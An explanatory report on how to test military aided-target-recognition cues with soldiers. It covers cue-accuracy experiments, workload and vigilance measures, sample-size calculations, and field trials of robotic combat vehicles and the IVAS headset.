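The C5ISR Center's perception laboratory brings in soldiers for a week at a time to take part in several experiments. *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these experiments, on cues that point slightly to one side of the target. The analysis used data from 29 soldiers, who each did 150 searches with a simulated thermal sensor. Every scene contained a row of people, and the soldier had 60 seconds to find the one holding a rifle.

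| Graybeal and colleagues (2024): most distant people | Correct within 60 seconds | Average time saved by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70.6% | |
| Cue on the target | 99.3% | 21 seconds |
| Cue 1 degree off | 98.6% | 18 seconds |
| Cue 3 degrees off | 94.9% | 13 seconds |
| Cue 5 degrees off | 94.5% | 13 seconds |

Even a cue that was five degrees off was much better than none. An error of one degree did little harm, probably because the sensor's zoomed view was 2.7 degrees wide, so a soldier who centred the view on the cue could still see the target. With an error of three degrees, the soldier had to search again. A designer could therefore start by requiring a pointing error of less than half the width of the zoomed view. Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq (2019), in *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks*, had used the same method with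 errors of one to four degrees, and found that these errors mattered little at close range and more as distance grew.

These are good measurements of one step in the job. But every scene contained exactly one armed man, every cue was meant for him, and the soldiers had no other duties. A soldier who looked where the cue pointed and saw only unarmed people knew to keep looking. In the field, the same sight could mean that the cue was false, and a sensible gunner might move on. A badly placed cue could then help much less.

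After a simple comparison like this one, the tester can make the job more realistic in stages. The first stage should add the soldier's other duties (radio calls, reports and supervising a robot) at the rates in the workload estimate. Adding them separately shows how much of any loss in performance they cause.

Targets should then become as rare as they are on the mission, which takes many hours of testing. In the armoured vehicle example, the aid leaves two hostile vehicles an hour unmarked, so a tester who wants to see how crews handle 125 such vehicles needs about 63 crew-hours. Some testers will have to measure speed with more targets than is realistic, then run a smaller number of long watches with few targets to find out whether people keep looking.

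The trial also needs wrong cues and some uncued targets, which should be rarer and less predictable than the civilian in the 2022 checkpoint experiment. The wrong cues should include ones an enemy would try to cause. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, calls for tests against "a thinking enemy", who would put out decoys once he knew what the aid detected.

Testers should measure a soldier's response to the aid's first failure separately, because people who have just seen an aid fail are more careful for a while. The aid should work correctly for a long time and then make one serious error without warning. Each soldier can provide only one such observation. Monfort and colleagues showed every participant a very bad aid during training so that the first shock would be over before the test began. This made their comparison between aids cleaner, but it meant they couldn't measure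 the response to a first failure, which may matter most in combat.

How long a trial should last depends on the kind of decline it is meant to find. An hour is enough to show most of the vigilance decrement, but discomfort from a headset can take longer to appear. In a 2022 Army test described in C4ISRNET's *Microsoft’s ‘mixed reality’ goggles left troops with headaches*, 80 per cent of the soldiers who felt unwell said their symptoms began within three hours, so a three-hour trial would have missed the other fifth. Testing the effects of lost sleep requires keeping soldiers awake for a night.

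### What each measure misses

No single measure can tell a tester both that something is wrong and why.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, misses and false alarms | Whether the crew got the right answer | The effort it took, and how close the crew was to failing |
| Time to look, decide and act | Which step is slow | Speed that comes from careless checking |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the work felt | Errors the soldier didn't notice, and brief peaks in load |
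| Secondary detection task | Whether the soldier has attention to spare | Whether a slow response means overload or boredom |
| Eye tracking | Where the soldier looked | Whether the soldier took in what was there |
| Situation-awareness questions | What the soldier knew at that moment | What the soldier would have noticed without being asked |

A test can show an effect on response time but none on accuracy. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), ten people looked for a missile launcher in simulated radar images that also contained up to four cargo trucks. The trucks had no effect on hits, false alarms or confidence, but people took longer when there were two or three trucks, a delay that would matter in a busy headquarters.

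Ratings can also stay similar when performance differs greatly. In the tank experiment by Monfort and colleagues, the two kinds of aid had similar effects on trust and NASA-TLX workload, despite the fourfold difference in missed tanks. People with the aid that missed tanks said the work drained them more, presumably because they kept searching. They also did better with that aid, so a buyer who went by how tired people felt would have chosen the wrong one.

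A secondary detection task measures attention more directly. The person presses a switch when they notice a simple light, sound or vibration, and slower or missed responses suggest they have little attention to spare. The International Organization for Standardization's 2015 version gives a signal every three to five seconds, or about 900 an hour, while the person does another job. Another version, the psychomotor vigilance task, takes ten minutes and is done without another job, so it is better suited to checking how sleepy a soldier is before and after a watch.

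Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, warns that people may respond slowly because they have too much to do, or because they have too little to do and have stopped paying attention. Drivers have responded more slowly when a car was partly driving itself, and some researchers took this to mean that supervising the car was hard work. Biondi's own team took a similar result to mean that drivers had disengaged. Biondi advises researchers to consider the task and the person's experience, and to collect other evidence that could prove their preferred explanation wrong.

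Changing the load can help a tester tell whether a gunner who responds slowly is overloaded or disengaged. If responses speed up when the tester removes a third of the cues, the gunner was probably overloaded. If they stay slow or get slower, disengagement is more likely, and the gaze record may show long stretches without scanning. A vibration would be a poor choice of signal for a gunner who receives target cues through a vibrating belt. A signal every four seconds also requires 900 button presses an hour, which may keep a bored gunner more alert than usual.

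Eye tracking gives a precise record of looking but none of understanding, as the radiologists who missed the gorilla showed.

A tester can pause a simulation to ask soldiers what they have understood, as Pei and colleagues did. Pausing is hard in a live exercise, and a soldier who has just been asked about the left flank will probably watch it afterwards. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a repeatable set-up for such work. It connects a battle simulator to the map software that soldiers use, and varies how the map shows uncertainty about the identity of targets that an aid has found.

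Col. Pickler described the goal as agreement between software and analysts, but agreement doesn't show that either is right. If the analysts were right about 80 per cent of targets and the software copied all their judgements, the two would agree on every target and both be wrong about one in five. A test therefore has to use targets whose identity the testers know.

### How many soldiers and how many cues

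A small trial can easily miss a serious problem. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new aid reduces detection of uncued civilians as much as the perfect aid in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* did, from 45 to 28 per cent. With proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of observations needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

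The value 7.85 sets the test's power at 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so the test will detect a real drop of this size four times in five. The formula gives 122 observations in each condition, and a slightly more exact version gives 125. Smaller effects need far more observations. Detecting a fall from 45 to 38 per cent would take about 780 in each condition.

These observations have to be independent. Ten civilians shown to one soldier don't give ten independent observations, because a soldier with a good eye will find most of them and one absorbed in the robot will miss most of them. If each soldier sees *m* civilians and *r* is the correlation between two results from the same soldier, the tester has to multiply the required number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

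| Correlation within a soldier | Observations per condition | Soldiers per condition, with ten civilians each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 238 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 350 | 35 |

The radar experiment is an extreme case, with ten people judging 1,560 images each, or 15,600 in all. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, these would be equivalent to about 200 independent judgements for estimating how well operators in general do.

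A test needs fewer soldiers if each one works both with and without the aid, because a soldier's eyesight then affects both scores. The civilian experiment, which had only 20 people, benefited from this design. The design doesn't work for surprises, because soldiers who have met one unexpected civilian will look for the next. A test of the first surprise therefore needs a separate group for each condition.

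Wrong cues raise a different problem, because the tester wants to show that crews rarely follow them. Suppose the requirement is that crews follow fewer than 5 per cent of wrong cues. A crew that follows exactly 5 per cent has a 0.95*ⁿ* chance of getting through *n* wrong cues without following any. This chance falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 59, so the tester needs about 60 wrong cues, with none followed, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the crew meets the requirement. If the crew follows one, the number rises to 93.

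How long this takes depends on how good the aid is. The last column below uses the 67 cues an hour from the armoured vehicle example.

| Share of cues that are wrong | Cues needed to get 60 wrong ones | Time for one gunner |
|---|---|---|
| 73% (the aid in the valley) | 82 | 1.2 hours |
| 17% (the arrow experiment) | about 350 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 6,000 | 90 hours |

It is harder to show that people can cope with an aid's errors when the aid rarely makes them. Planting extra wrong cues would shorten the test, but it would also teach the crew to expect errors, and an accurate aid is dangerous because its users don't expect them. A fairer test would have 60 gunners each work for about 90 minutes with an aid that makes one error in 100 cues. This would still take 6,000 cues, but it would give 60 first failures from 60 different people, which is much better evidence about the army's gunners than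 60 failures from one person.

Few trials will have 60 gunners. If 20 soldiers each meet one unexpected wrong cue and none follows it, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The zero-mistake rule is also harsh on good crews, since a group of 60 gunners with a true rate of only 2 per cent would have a 30 per cent chance of passing. A tester should set the acceptable error rate and the trial size together, before anyone sees the results.

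### Robots that could recognise targets when parked

In the summer of 2020, a platoon at Fort Carson in Colorado spent about a month with four experimental Robotic Combat Vehicles. These were old M113 troop carriers that soldiers drove by remote control from inside Bradley vehicles. Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* reports that each robot needed two people, a driver and a gunner who also ran the sensors. The soldiers trained for two weeks, fired live ammunition for one week, and then manoeuvred for two weeks through mountains, desert and a mock town.

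The robots carried aided target recognition. Brig. Gen. Richard Ross Coffman, who directed the Army's armoured vehicle programmes, said it worked well when the robot was stationary. When the robot moved, the weapon and its sights bounced too much for the software to get a clear picture. Coffman added that the Army still had to work out how to pass a cue to the gunner on the move (Roque, *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*).

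A trial on a parked vehicle would not have revealed either problem. The experiment also uncovered needs that nobody had written into a specification. One driver pointed out that he could hear nothing because the robot had no microphone. Maj. Corey Wallace said the operators had "a lot on their plates" as they used the vehicles to fight, sent reports and arranged casualty evacuation. The Army therefore considered adding an experienced sergeant to supervise each pair of robots. That would make five people for two vehicles, while the Army's aim for 2035 was one person for 12.

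Neither article gives a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or a workload score, so it is unclear what "works" means. The soldiers said they needed only about 30 minutes to learn to operate the robots, which impressed Coffman. That is encouraging about the controls, but learning when the target recognition is likely to be wrong would take much longer, and nothing in either article suggests that anyone measured it.

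### The IVAS headset

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a headset with a see-through display, thermal and low-light sensors, and a link to the sight on a soldier's rifle. Its tests matter because many designers want to put their boxes and arrows on this kind of display. Unlike the robot experiment, the tests also compared the system directly with the equipment soldiers already had.

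DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* describes the main trial, at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. An infantry company ran two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also used both sets of equipment on three firing ranges, by day and by night. The company was more successful in its missions with its current equipment. On the range where soldiers moved in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, eyestrain or tunnel vision, and some complained that they couldn't tell friend from foe.

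Three missions are too few to support a comparison by themselves, since the weather or a clever opposing commander could account for the difference. The firing results are more convincing because the task was the same each time, though the public report gives no figures. A year later, DOT&E said it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because the headsets in the trial did not represent the ones the Army would produce. The comparison still showed that this version was worse than the equipment the Army already had.

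The Army was already committed by the time of the trial, having received permission 18 months earlier, in December 2020, to buy up to 10,000 headsets. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) recommended that, before its next test, the programme define what level of acceptance by soldiers would be good enough. Without such a standard, a programme can treat almost any result as progress. In 2026, GAO reported that nearly 10,000 headsets didn't meet soldiers' needs and would go into storage. Officials told Task & Purpose that the Army had decided against fielding them because of soldiers' comments and poor reliability.

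Later versions received less demanding tests. In August 2024 two squads tried IVAS 1.2 in an event that DOT&E says was not meant to be operationally representative. DOT&E asked for a realistic and stressful trial, and the Army scheduled one for April 2025. According to DOT&E, the Army then cancelled the trial and stopped work on IVAS. As a result, people outside the programme cannot tell whether the redesigned headset would have performed better than the old equipment.

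The successor to IVAS is Soldier Borne Mission Command, for which Anduril and two other companies are building prototypes. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), an Anduril executive says that Army Rangers tried the company's first version at its Seattle test site that summer. He says that some functions that once took 21 button presses now take two, and that the display weighs about 110 grams. These changes address real complaints about IVAS, but this is the maker's own account, and in August the company was still waiting for permission to release the Rangers' comments. Tests of the next version should begin in early 2027, with a production decision possible in fiscal 2028. That leaves time to repeat the 2022 comparison with current equipment and to add a condition in which the headset shows no target cues, so that testers can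 separate the effects of the cues from those of the display.

### What the trials of 2025 and 2026 have reported

Public accounts of the newest aids contain more praise than measurement. Lafontaine quotes the leader of the C5ISR Center's drone project, who said automatic detection was "a huge hit" with soldiers in 2025, but doesn't report how many targets were found or missed, or how many cues were false. The centre sensibly adapts the software to soldiers' comments, but soldiers can't comment on targets that both they and the aid missed.

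The planned flight test at Yuma could fill part of this gap cheaply. The drones will record video over ground where the testers know what is present. Soldiers could later watch the same recordings, with and without the software's marks, while also answering a radio. The recordings could include a few targets that the software had missed. The centre's laboratory already has the methods and staff for this.

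### Warning signs and what to test next

The table assumes that the tester has a log of each cue and the soldier's response to it.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The crew with the aid finds fewer targets than the aid alone | The crew rejects good cues, or false cues bury them | Replay the same scenes with a higher threshold |
| The crew with the aid does no better than without it | The targets are easy to see, or the cues are late or misplaced | Repeat at longer range and in clutter, and measure the pointing error |
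| The crew finds cued targets but misses uncued ones | Attentional tunnelling, or complacency | Make some uncued targets appear during a check and others between checks. Misses during checks suggest tunnelling |
| Responses to a secondary signal are slow | Overload or disengagement | Remove a third of the cues and see whether responses speed up |
| Workload ratings fall while errors rise | The crew has stopped checking | Plant a few wrong cues in a feed from which nobody can fire |
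| Cues go unopened | Too many cues, or too many false ones | Halve the number of cues while keeping the same precision |
| Results are good when parked and poor on the move | An unsteady sensor, or a display that is hard to read in motion | Score the aid alone on video from a moving vehicle, then add the crew |
| Performance drops after an hour or more | Vigilance decrement, discomfort or lack of sleep | Repeat after a break, then with a different display |
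| Soldiers like the aid but their scores don't improve | Novelty, or relief from a tedious search that they already did well | Compare it with current equipment over several days, with half the soldiers starting on each |
| The average is good but a few soldiers do badly | Some people stop searching when the aid is silent | Retest those soldiers with more uncued targets and a record of their gaze |
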